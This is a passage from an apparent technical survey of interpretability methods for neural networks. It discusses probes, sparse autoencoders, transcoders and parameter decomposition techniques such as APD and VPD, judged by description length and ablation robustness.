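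Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making it seem that a network doesn't use information it needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets correctly. Probes could decode the nesting depth at each position, but ablating the directions the probes used had almost no effect. Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its opening partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, whereas blocking a random connection reduced it by about one point. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network relies on finding the partner and doesn't need the depth.

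Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why an ablation with no effect is weak evidence. If the activations store a value y twice, as (y, y), removing the first copy, which the probe reads, leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. In every case Jiang checked, a probe refitted after this kind of ablation was as accurate as the original. Jiang then applied Elazar and colleagues' repeated erasure method to two pretrained language models that had learned to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Removing a single direction had changed little. Removing 256 directions reduced the models' accuracy above chance by 71 and 89 per cent, while removing 256 random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent.

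By this standard, if a new probe can still find depth after the ablation, the bracket experiment doesn't show that the network can do without depth. The phrase-boundary result in BERT is more secure because Elazar and colleagues kept removing information until linear probes could no longer find the boundaries. But Jiang's networks had been trained to output the very quantity the probes were reading, so we would expect them to need it. The experiments discredit a common test, but they don't show that networks use most of what probes can read. The erasure was also incomplete in most of the pretrained models, and it targets only information that a linear probe can find.

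*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses features from a sparse autoencoder to break down a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The features that contributed most to the probe and those that most affected the model's answers overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Ablating features that the two groups shared changed up to 27 per cent of answers. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and ablating random features changed 1 per cent. A single probe can therefore combine information that affects the model's answers with information that has little effect on them.

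### Sparse autoencoders as codes

A probe can only test for properties that researchers have already thought of. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the procedure by predicting activations from a set of known properties, but researchers still have to choose the set. A sparse autoencoder learns its own set. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero number by a fixed direction and adds the results to approximate the original vector. The directions make up the dictionary, and researchers call each entry a feature, although the network may not use it.

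Ayonrinde and colleagues treat this as a two-part message. The sender transmits the decoder once and then the non-zero numbers for each vector. If the dictionary has D features, of which L₀ are active on a typical vector, and each active value takes B bits, the length per vector is at most

L₀ (B + log₂ D).

MDL selects the autoencoder that gives the shortest description of the activations, among those whose error is within an agreed tolerance. This discourages very small and very large dictionaries. A small one needs many active features per vector, so their values take many bits, while a large one needs few active features but takes more bits to identify each of them.

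For one layer of the language model GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider an autoencoder with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, using 7 bits for each active feature's value. This code takes 1,405 bits per vector, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 activations directly. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one entry is ever active. They calculate that this would take 13,993 bits, but their own formula gives about 2,006. Both figures are higher than 1,405, although Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, which captures only 93 per cent of the variance.

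The memorising dictionary in Erik's objection to Sharkey looks much better, because it has entries only for vectors that occur. Suppose there are 2²⁰ (about a million) training vectors, and a sparse dictionary has 4,096 features, with 32 active on each vector and 8 bits for each value. There are about 2²⁶⁶ ways to choose 32 features out of 4,096, so it takes 266 bits to identify the active features and another 256 for their values, for a total of 522 bits per vector. (The formula above gives 640 because it includes bits for the order of the features, which the receiver doesn't need.) The memorising dictionary, with one entry per training vector, needs only 20 bits to identify the right entry, and it reproduces every training vector exactly.

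The result changes completely once we also count the bits needed to describe the dictionary. If each vector has 768 numbers at 8 bits each, a dictionary entry takes 6,144 bits. Dividing the dictionary's bits among the million vectors gives these totals.

| Bits per vector | 4,096 features | One entry per vector |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the active entries | 266 | 20 |
| Their values | 256 | 0 |
| Share of the dictionary | 24 | 6,144 |
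| Total | 546 | 6,164 |

Memorising now takes 20 bits more than sending the vectors without a dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that describing the decoder takes a fixed number of bits, which becomes negligible as the dataset grows, and in practice they count only the bits for the feature values. That is reasonable for comparing dictionaries of modest size, but it omits the penalty on a dictionary that grows with the data.

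### Features that can be understood separately

An ordinary file-compression program might also shorten the activations, but nobody could understand its output one piece at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several active features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. Without this requirement, a reader might have to learn how features interact, and 4,096 features form about 8.4 million pairs. Decoders that add up directions meet the requirement, as do decoders that arrange features in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is.

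The requirement applies to reconstructing the activations, but later parts of the network may not treat the features separately. In the French-and-dog network, each feature adds its own number to h, so the code for h is perfectly additive. However, the two features cancel when they occur together, so explaining the outputs requires knowing how they interact.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained autoencoders of different widths to a mean squared error of about 0.0150 and rounded the feature values to roughly 5 bits each, which changed the error by only about 0.0001. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and their codes were long because they had to include so many values. Wide dictionaries with few active features learned something close to whole digits, but identifying each active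 feature took more bits, which also made the code long. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

This result is encouraging because MDL avoided both memorised examples and meaningless fragments without anyone having to judge what was interpretable. It supports the claim that short descriptions are easier to understand. However, the autoencoders described the images themselves, not a trained network, so the experiment did not test whether short descriptions identify a network's mechanisms.

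### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The narrower features don't always draw a useful distinction. For example, Ayonrinde and colleagues cite a case where a dictionary for a language model had dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

Their explanation uses two properties, A and B. Suppose each occurs in a tenth of inputs, independently of the other. A dictionary with one feature for each property has 0.2 active features per input on average. A dictionary with separate features for A alone, B alone and both together has only 0.19, because one feature is active instead of two when A and B coincide. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, so a training method that rewards sparsity favours the second. But the first gives a shorter description. If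 each feature is coded separately, stating which features are active takes 0.938 bits per input with two features and 0.954 with three.

Now suppose that A and B occur together in 8 per cent of inputs, and each occurs without the other in 2 per cent. Each property is as common as before, so the two-feature code still takes 0.938 bits, but the three-feature code takes only 0.685. MDL now favours splitting, although only the data have changed and the network might compute A and B separately in both cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together.

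Feature absorption can occur when one property implies another. Suppose animals appear in 10 per cent of inputs, and birds, which are all animals, in 2 per cent. An autoencoder with an "animal" feature and a "bird" feature would normally activate both for a bird. But it can activate only the bird feature if that feature also includes the animal direction, which reduces the average number of active features per input from 0.12 to 0.10. The animal feature then appears to detect animals but misses every bird. Ablating it to test whether the network uses the concept of an animal will give a misleading result for birds.

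Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging the features in a tree, so that the sender mentions "bird" only when "animal" is active. They show that this always takes fewer bits than separately coding two features that are never active together, though in this example the saving is tiny, 0.541 bits against 0.544. If "animal" and "bird" are both active for birds and each has its own code, the description takes 0.610 bits, so with separate codes MDL favours absorption. A code that exploits the fact that the absorbed features never occur together would also take 0.541 bits, because it distinguishes the same three cases as the tree. Description length would then give no reason to prefer either the tree or the absorbed features over the other.

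Properties that vary continuously cause a related problem. Compass directions, for instance, form a circle, and an autoencoder can cover the circle with many features, one for each small arc. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that an autoencoder may reduce its loss this way instead of learning rarer features.

As a remedy, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) proposes grouping directions into blocks that are active or inactive together. Suppose the 4,096 directions in the earlier example form 1,024 blocks of four, with eight blocks active. The code still includes 32 values, but identifying the active blocks takes about 65 bits instead of the 266 needed for separate features, so the total falls from 522 bits to 321. The saving is real only if the blocks reconstruct the activations equally well, which depends on whether the directions tend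 to occur in groups. On the paper's visual data, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and smaller blocks did better as the dictionary grew. This shows that blocks suit the activations, but later layers might still use the directions within a block separately.

### When the replacement computes differently

Chris Olah of Anthropic thinks that covering a continuous feature with many discrete ones mainly makes the description less simple. This makes the network harder to understand, but the description isn't necessarily false. He is more worried about transcoders. An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input and may use a different method than the layer does.

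Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which the right method is known. A layer takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values, handling each number separately. It uses two units per number, one for positive values and one for negative, so that

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Most inputs are zero in most positions. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these units.

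Olah then repeated one input, p, in the data. It is 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The original layer needs three active units for p, one for each 1, and does not treat p specially. When p made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder memorised it, learning an extra feature that responds to p as a whole and outputs all three 1s. For example, such a feature could add up the first three inputs, subtract 2, and output the result in each of the first three positions if it is positive. This gives the right answer for p, but for an input that starts 1, 1, 0.5, the feature by itself outputs 0.5 in all three positions.

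Olah found that such features form when the data repeat an input and training rewards sparsity, and that the strength of the effect depends on the product of the two. Including the dictionary in the description length would not prevent this. In the earlier example, each active feature takes about 20 bits to describe, so using one in place of three saves 40 bits every time p appears. A transcoder feature has an input direction and an output direction, which together take 12,288 bits, so the extra feature shortens the total description once p has appeared 308 times. If p made up 5 per cent of a million inputs, it would appear about 50,000 times. The wrong description would therefore be shorter, and more data of the same kind would widen the gap.

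Olah tried to fix this by comparing the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder, which are tables of how each output responds to small changes in each input. A small change to the first number in p changes only the first output in the original layer, but all three in the memorising feature. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians. The penalty can be estimated with little compute by testing random directions of change. Adding it removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three positions in p remained slightly distorted.

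Matching Jacobians is a good idea because it uses evidence about causes, and a transcoder that matches outputs for the wrong reasons will often respond wrongly to small changes in its input. But Olah stresses that the work is very preliminary. A transcoder may be able to keep the penalty low by using features that have large weights but are barely active. An exact match may not even be desirable, because under superposition one feature can be spread over many neurons that also represent other things. The Jacobian then includes many small effects that a good description should leave out.

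Transcoders that cover several layers can differ more from the network in how they compute their outputs. An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce the network's activations after each layer, which limits how different its method can be. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute directly to the outputs of several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy network of logical operations whose true circuit is known, that such a transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. For example, if one layer computes whether A and B are both true and a later layer combines the result with C, the transcoder might use A, B and C directly and skip the intermediate result. Its outputs would still be correct, but someone who relied on its circuit would have no reason to look for the intermediate step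 in the network.

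## Finding short descriptions of parameters

A transcoder is a new function that imitates a layer, so it can compute the layer's outputs differently from the layer itself. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into components. The explainer *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as automatically breaking a network down into all the elementary mechanisms it contains.

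Searching for short descriptions of a network's parameters is the most direct use of MDL in interpretability, because description length helps to define what a mechanism is. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for components that sum to the network's weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for each input. The researchers think such components could fairly be called the network's mechanisms. A component can include parts of many neurons and layers. For instance, the fact that the sky is blue might be stored across several layers and still form one component. Erasing that component should leave the network's outputs on other subjects unchanged.

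### From bits per input to a training objective

Suppose someone explains what a network did on one input by sending a colleague the components it used. Each matrix in a component has a rank, which is the smallest number of pairs of vectors that can express it. A matrix with m rows, n columns and rank r takes r(m + n) numbers in this form, compared with mn for a full list of its entries. If there are C components and each number takes b bits, the explanation for input x has length

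L(x) = Σ s(x) [log₂ C + b Σ r(m + n)].

The outer sum runs over components, and s(x) is 1 if x needs the component and 0 otherwise. The inner sum runs over the matrices in that component. The term log₂ C identifies the component, and the rest describes its contents. When the matrices are of similar size and log₂ C is comparatively small, minimising L(x) amounts to minimising the total rank of the components in use, the quantity Braun and colleagues start from.

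For example, a 10 × 40 matrix has 400 entries, which take 3,200 bits at 8 bits each. If the matrix is split into 40 rank-one components and only one is needed to process a given input, identifying that component and listing its 50 numbers takes about 405 bits. Sending all 40 components would take 16,000 bits, five times as many as the matrix. The decomposition therefore shortens the explanation of how the network processes each input, but lengthens the description of the network as a whole.

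Braun and colleagues propose attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into components using three training losses. The first penalises any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. For the second, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component influenced the output, runs the network with only the most influential ones, and penalises any change in the output. The third penalises the strengths of the pairs of vectors that make up each component's matrices, in a way that pushes weak pairs towards zero. It is a substitute for penalising rank directly, since rank changes in jumps, as the code length of a weight does.

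In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the reduced network to match some of the original's internal activations, because the components might otherwise produce the right outputs through a different computation.

### Toy tests

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One type stores features in superposition, either 5 in 2 dimensions or 40 in 10. Each feature uses its own column of the weight matrix, so the columns are the natural mechanisms. APD recovered the columns' directions almost exactly, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 in the smaller network and 0.996 in the larger (1 is a perfect match). Its components were about 11 and 7 per cent too small, respectively. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, can find at most two components in the smaller network.

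Another network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, one for each input number. APD found a component for each function. Ablating half of the components changed the outputs only slightly if the components for the active inputs remained, and much more if they did not. Some components also partly computed a second function. This happened more often when Braun and colleagues spread the neurons over two layers.

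APD often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer. The network with five features required a change to how APD estimates influence, and the change did not help elsewhere. If APD kept too many components on each input, it spread one function over several of them. This sensitivity weakens the toy results as evidence about larger networks, because researchers who know the right answer can adjust the settings until APD finds it. Braun and colleagues had less trouble with larger toy models, however. APD also requires a lot of computation, since each component can be as large as the whole network.

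In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced SPD, a method they developed because APD takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to hyperparameters. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take up far less memory than APD's components. It trains a second network to predict which subcomponents are needed for an input, instead of estimating this from gradients, and checks the predictions by weakening the other subcomponents by random amounts. The experiments were mainly on toy models.

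### Causal importance and the five losses

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended SPD to a complete language model with a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and they trained it on the Pile, a large collection of text.

A rank-one subcomponent is the product of two vectors, U and V. It measures how far the incoming activations extend along V and writes a proportional amount along U. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

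For every position in a text, a second network gives each subcomponent a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1. Setting the subcomponent to any strength from g to 1 should leave the output unchanged, so one with g = 0 should be removable, completely or partly, while one with g = 1 must stay at full strength. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the second network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. VPD uses this network to find the description but does not count it in the description's length.

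Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging permitted ablations that a search can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random permitted ablations |
| Importance minimality | The total causal importance of the subcomponents at each position |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many positions |
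| Weight difference | Any gap between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents |

VPD treats whatever remains of that gap as an extra component, which always has an importance of zero.

### Why low rank is not enough

A rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated mechanisms. Suppose one mechanism reads direction a and writes direction u, while another reads b and also writes u. Their matrices are uaᵀ and ubᵀ, and the sum, u(a + b)ᵀ, still has rank one. If no input needs both mechanisms, each input needs at most one subcomponent whether the mechanisms are merged or separate, so neither rank nor the importance loss favours separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some subcomponents, which took part in two unrelated computations depending on the sign of the activation along V.

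The frequency penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important at n positions is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). A subcomponent that is fully important at 1,024 positions contributes about 10,241, whereas two that are each fully important at 512 contribute about 9,219 together, so splitting the first into the other two reduces the loss.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the formula in terms of bits. Rounding errors in a subcomponent's numbers do harm each time the network uses that subcomponent. If the harm grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number to keep the total harm the same. Frequently used subcomponents therefore have longer descriptions. Bushnaq and colleagues say they found the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best choice.

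The penalty also rewards splitting one real mechanism into two, each marked as important for half of the original's inputs. The ablation losses have to prevent this.

### A component for every input

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case of such splitting. For each data point, someone invents a low-rank component that gives exactly the network's output on that point, and marks it as important only there. They then add another component, equal to the network's weights minus the sum of the invented components, and mark it as never important. The components sum to the original weights, each data point needs only one of them, and every output is correct. Yet they amount to a lookup table of the dataset and can be constructed without looking inside the network.

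Counting the bits needed to state every component would penalise this decomposition, as it penalised the memorising dictionary for activations. VPD's losses count only what each input uses, so VPD instead excludes the lookup table by requiring that the components an input doesn't need be removable in any combination, not just all at once.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight, which multiplies its input by 2, and there are three data points. Each data point's invented component is 2, and the leftover component is 2 − 6 = −4. On the first data point, the network gives the right answer with only that point's component, and also with all four components, because 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2. But if someone keeps only the first two components, the network multiplies by 4. The three components that don't belong to the first data point can be removed only as a group, because they add up to zero.

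The same thing can happen with two components of a real network. If one adds 5 to an output and the other subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together could count both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so VPD counts both as important. This makes the description longer, but it includes two parts that affect the output.

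This requirement can also rule out a short rule that is false of a network. Someone could try to describe the network that stores a hundred digits using the weights of another network, with the same architecture, that adds numbers from two lists. They could propose the adding network's weights as one component, and the difference between the two sets of weights as a second component that is never important. The components would sum to the original weights, and every output would be right. Counting bits would favour this false description, but partly removing the second component would leave a mixture of the two networks, which is very unlikely to give the right digits.

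Braun and colleagues argued that components could not split indefinitely because they must sum to the original weights. The leftover component shows that this requirement alone does not prevent indefinite splitting, although APD also has to select the right components by their estimated influence.

Another reason Bushnaq and colleagues want the stricter test is that it lets explanations of single inputs combine. If one set of components explains the output on one data point and another set explains it on a second, a network containing both sets should still give the right output on both. Researchers could then build up from single examples to behaviours such as closing brackets. In the lookup table, by contrast, combining two explanations makes both fail.

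There are too many combinations to test them all. At an average position in the language model, about 9,767 live subcomponents are supposedly not needed, so there are 2^9,767 ways to keep or remove them, not counting partial removal. VPD therefore tries random combinations and also uses gradients to search for damaging ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial loss, such a search could find ablations that made the outputs worse than random guesses.

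### Results on a language model

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to activations and back. By the end of training, 9,972 were still live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average position used 205 of them. Those 205 contain at most about 790,000 numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the matrices. All the live subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the full set may be no shorter than the weights it describes.

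The table gives the model's cross-entropy on new text when different subcomponents remain. The last column is the share of the original pretraining compute at which the model first reached that loss.

| What remains | Cross-entropy | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
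| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The impressive figure of 2.72 only confirms that the subcomponents add up to nearly the right weights, so it is weak evidence about the short description. The 205 subcomponents alone give 2.94, so the typical probability of the correct next token is about a fifth lower than in the original model. They leave out much of what the model gained later in training.

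The adversarial results are worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and ablated models' token probabilities, which is zero when the two match. The search found more damaging ablations when it ran for more steps.

| Search steps | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

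A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents does far more damage to the model's predictions than making every token equally likely.

This doesn't mean that VPD has produced a lookup table. A lookup table's components cancel only in special combinations, so it would also fail under random ablations, and the model still does fairly well under those. But tests with random ablations could miss subtler mistakes about which parts an input needs.

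Changing the number of available subcomponents gives further evidence against wholesale memorisation. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, twice and four times the original number, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once in a million tokens. Transcoders used nearly all their features regardless of how many they had. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that 57 per cent of the features in a small transcoder had several close matches in a larger one, compared with 2.7 per cent of VPD's subcomponents. This second comparison is weaker evidence because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run.

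When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD from different random starting points, the average similarity between a subcomponent's vectors and their best match in another run was 0.48 for U and 0.52 for V. Untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13, and transcoders trained in the usual way to imitate single layers scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network must have only one correct decomposition, and they may be right. But if several runs give different components with about the same total description length, researchers can't use description length to choose between them.

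Many subcomponents were easy to interpret. One responded to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". To test editing the model, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of a subcomponent involved in emoticons so that the model tended to complete them with the letter "o". Fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects than the edit, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a favourable case.

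### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. At any level of sparsity, VPD increased the model's loss less than the transcoders did, whether the researchers measured sparsity by active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed layer or active parameters.

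But unlike the transcoders, VPD was trained to match the model's final output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. With 16 active features per layer, transcoders that took the original model's activations as input raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. Someone who wants a sparse replacement for the model under known conditions might therefore do better with a transcoder.

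The transcoders were much less reliable when conditions changed. The same transcoders raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each one read activations that already contained the errors of earlier ones. Transcoders trained with those errors raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 when the errors were absent. They had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which the original layers don't do. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. Some of this stability is unsurprising because VPD's training covers many kinds of partial ablation, but it is still better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness than a low loss in a single condition.

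### How much robustness to demand

Requiring a decomposition to withstand every possible ablation would rule out some good descriptions. Under superposition, mechanisms that an input doesn't need still add small amounts of noise to the output. Suppose 50 unused mechanisms each add 1 and another 50 each subtract 1, so the total is zero. Removing a random selection usually changes the total by only about 5, but a search that removes exactly the 50 negative ones changes it by 50. Compact proofs have a similar difficulty with errors that usually cancel.

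Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find systematic faults rather than accidents of this kind, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same ablation for every text in a batch. An ablation tuned to the noise in one text is unlikely to damage many others, whereas a real fault in the decomposition should show up in most of them. The divergences in the table come from this restricted search, so noise in a single text is a poor explanation for the figure of 40.2.

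Bushnaq and colleagues have no general answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which ablations people will want to perform. For instance, someone might remove the subcomponents that matter only for biology and expect the model to behave normally on other subjects. If such edits work, a failure under some very unusual combination of ablations may not matter. They concede that the unused mechanisms in the noise example are slightly involved in the output, so leaving them out makes the description a little less faithful but much shorter.

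This is a sensible policy for editing, but it means that any claim to have found the network's mechanisms is relative to a set of ablations. Researchers should choose that set before they see the results, for the same reason that MDL requires a code to be fixed in advance. Otherwise they could excuse any failed ablation as one that nobody would want to perform. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable.

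### Grouping subcomponents by description length

A mechanism may use several weight matrices, but each VPD subcomponent belongs to only one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group subcomponents into larger components with a second application of MDL. If there are k groups, the cost of a grouping is

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is important and rᵢ is its total rank. A group counts as important whenever any of its members is. The first term is the number of bits needed to say which group is in use, and the second represents the length of its contents. The setting α determines how much the contents matter. As with sparse autoencoders, the cost leaves out the bits for sending the dictionary itself.

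Suppose there are about 1,024 groups, so identifying one takes 10 bits. Two rank-one subcomponents are each important at 100 positions, and they coincide at 90. Describing them separately takes 200 × (10 + α) bits. If they are merged, the result has rank two and is important at 110 positions, so describing it takes 110 × (10 + 2α) bits. Merging gives the shorter description if α is below 45. If the subcomponents coincided at only 50 positions, α would have to be below 5. With α set to 20, minimizing description length would mean merging them in the first case but not the second.

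The setting thus determines how subcomponents are divided into mechanisms, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune it carefully. They found most subcomponents interpretable without grouping and rarely used the groups in their analyses. Even with a well-tuned setting, the formula would favour merging separate mechanisms that tend to operate on the same text, as can happen with features in a sparse autoencoder. The formula also counts only joint activity at the same position, so it can fail to group parts of one attention mechanism that operate at different positions.

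### A test on larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on one weight matrix from each of three larger language models. They gave a language model four examples on which a component was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 20 per cent. VPD's components scored 37 per cent on GPT-2 small, 20 per cent on Gemma-2-2B and 22 per cent on Qwen-3-8B. Ignoring weak importances had greatly improved the scores that Bushnaq and colleagues reported for their own model, but it left the scores on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B near chance.

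Cao and colleagues also removed the components with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature and measured how specific the change was to that feature. For single features, VPD's edits were 0.5 to 0.9 times as specific as removing random components. ASPD, the method Cao and colleagues propose, was 2.7 to 6.7 times as specific as random removal. Its components scored 57 to 68 per cent on the odd-one-out test.

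These results are a serious warning about scaling VPD, although Cao and colleagues were comparing it with their own method. They also decomposed one matrix at a time, and VPD's designers say that several settings usually need adjusting for each new model. But needing this adjustment is itself a weakness, because nobody knows the right decomposition of a large model, so researchers can't tune the settings to match it.

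ASPD learns a sparse code for the activations and uses each feature to switch one rank-one component on or off. It trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output directly. Cao and colleagues argue that weights alone allow too many decompositions, and that activations help narrow them down. But they left out VPD's requirements that the components sum to the original weights and survive ablation in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects on their measures. ASPD's components may therefore be easier to understand and edit, but no more reliable than a transcoder's as a guide to how the matrix computes.

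### Describing only part of a network

Decomposing a large model completely would take a great deal of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, ICML 2026 workshop) decomposes only the mechanisms that the model needs to process a chosen set of inputs. All the other weights go into one leftover component, which doesn't count towards the description length.

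Training uses both the chosen prompts and ordinary text. On the chosen prompts, the subcomponents must reproduce the model's outputs even when a search removes the leftover weights in the most damaging way it can find. On ordinary text, the leftover weights stay in place. Ordinary text is included because the few chosen prompts use only some of the activation directions, and training on them alone doesn't constrain what the subcomponents do in the other directions. When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained without ordinary text, the subcomponents reproduced the outputs on the chosen prompts, but removing any of them severely disrupted the model on other text.

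For the four-layer model that VPD had decomposed, they chose code in CSS, a language for styling web pages. Their method found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7 per cent of the computation that the full decomposition had required. With only those subcomponents, the model's divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. In a separate check, they used two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". Runs from two random starting points gave very similar subcomponents. When they decomposed each prompt separately, 69 of the 77 subcomponents from the joint decomposition had a strong match.

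The best evidence comes from a larger, 12-layer model. Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of subcomponents specific to the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and swapped the output directions within each pair. The edited model completed the first prompt with "pd" and the second with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training had not optimised for swaps, so this tested a prediction about how the weights work. But they attempted only these two swaps, and short memorised phrases are an easy case.

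Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that a network may have several mechanisms for the same task. If some of them are enough to reproduce the output, a decomposition can leave the others among the leftover weights, and the description then omits them.

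## Testing whether the network runs the short description

Before Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped two output directions, their decomposition implied what the edited model would write. Interchange interventions use the same kind of prediction to test the intermediate steps of an algorithm. A researcher runs the network on one input, records an internal value, and puts that value into a run on another input. If the researcher has identified the value correctly, the algorithm predicts how the output will change.

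In the table of a hundred digits, suppose that a(3) is 7, b(8) is 5, a(5) is 4 and b(2) is 1. Then the answer is 2 for the pair (3, 8) and 5 for the pair (5, 2). If a network adds, replacing its value for a(3) with its value for a(5) in the run on (3, 8) should give 4 + 5 = 9, which isn't the answer for either pair. In the network that stores a hundred answers, no swap between these runs can give 9, because the only units active on these two inputs are connected to 2 and 5.

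Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that work on large models aims only for approximate causal abstraction, and this share measures how close the match is. Sometimes no single unit holds the relevant value, so *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) also defines distributed interventions, which re-express the activations in new coordinates and then swap some of those coordinates. Researchers still have to propose the algorithm, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that they may miss the network's structure if they test the wrong hypotheses.

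### One network, two readings

*Paper Spotlight*, a blog post from 2025, describes a network small enough to test by hand. The network computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The hidden unit h₁ copies the input x₁, h₂ copies x₂, and h₃ is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is greater than 1/2.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ | Output |
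|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, explain how the network works. Alice notices that h₁ − h₃ is 1 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is not, and that h₂ − h₃ is 1 when x₂ is 1 and x₁ is not. These two values add up to h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, so she concludes that the output unit computes OR. Bob notices that 1 − h₃ is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and that h₁ + h₂ − h₃ is 1 when at least one input is 1. The output is 1 only when both of his values are 1, so he concludes that the output unit computes AND.

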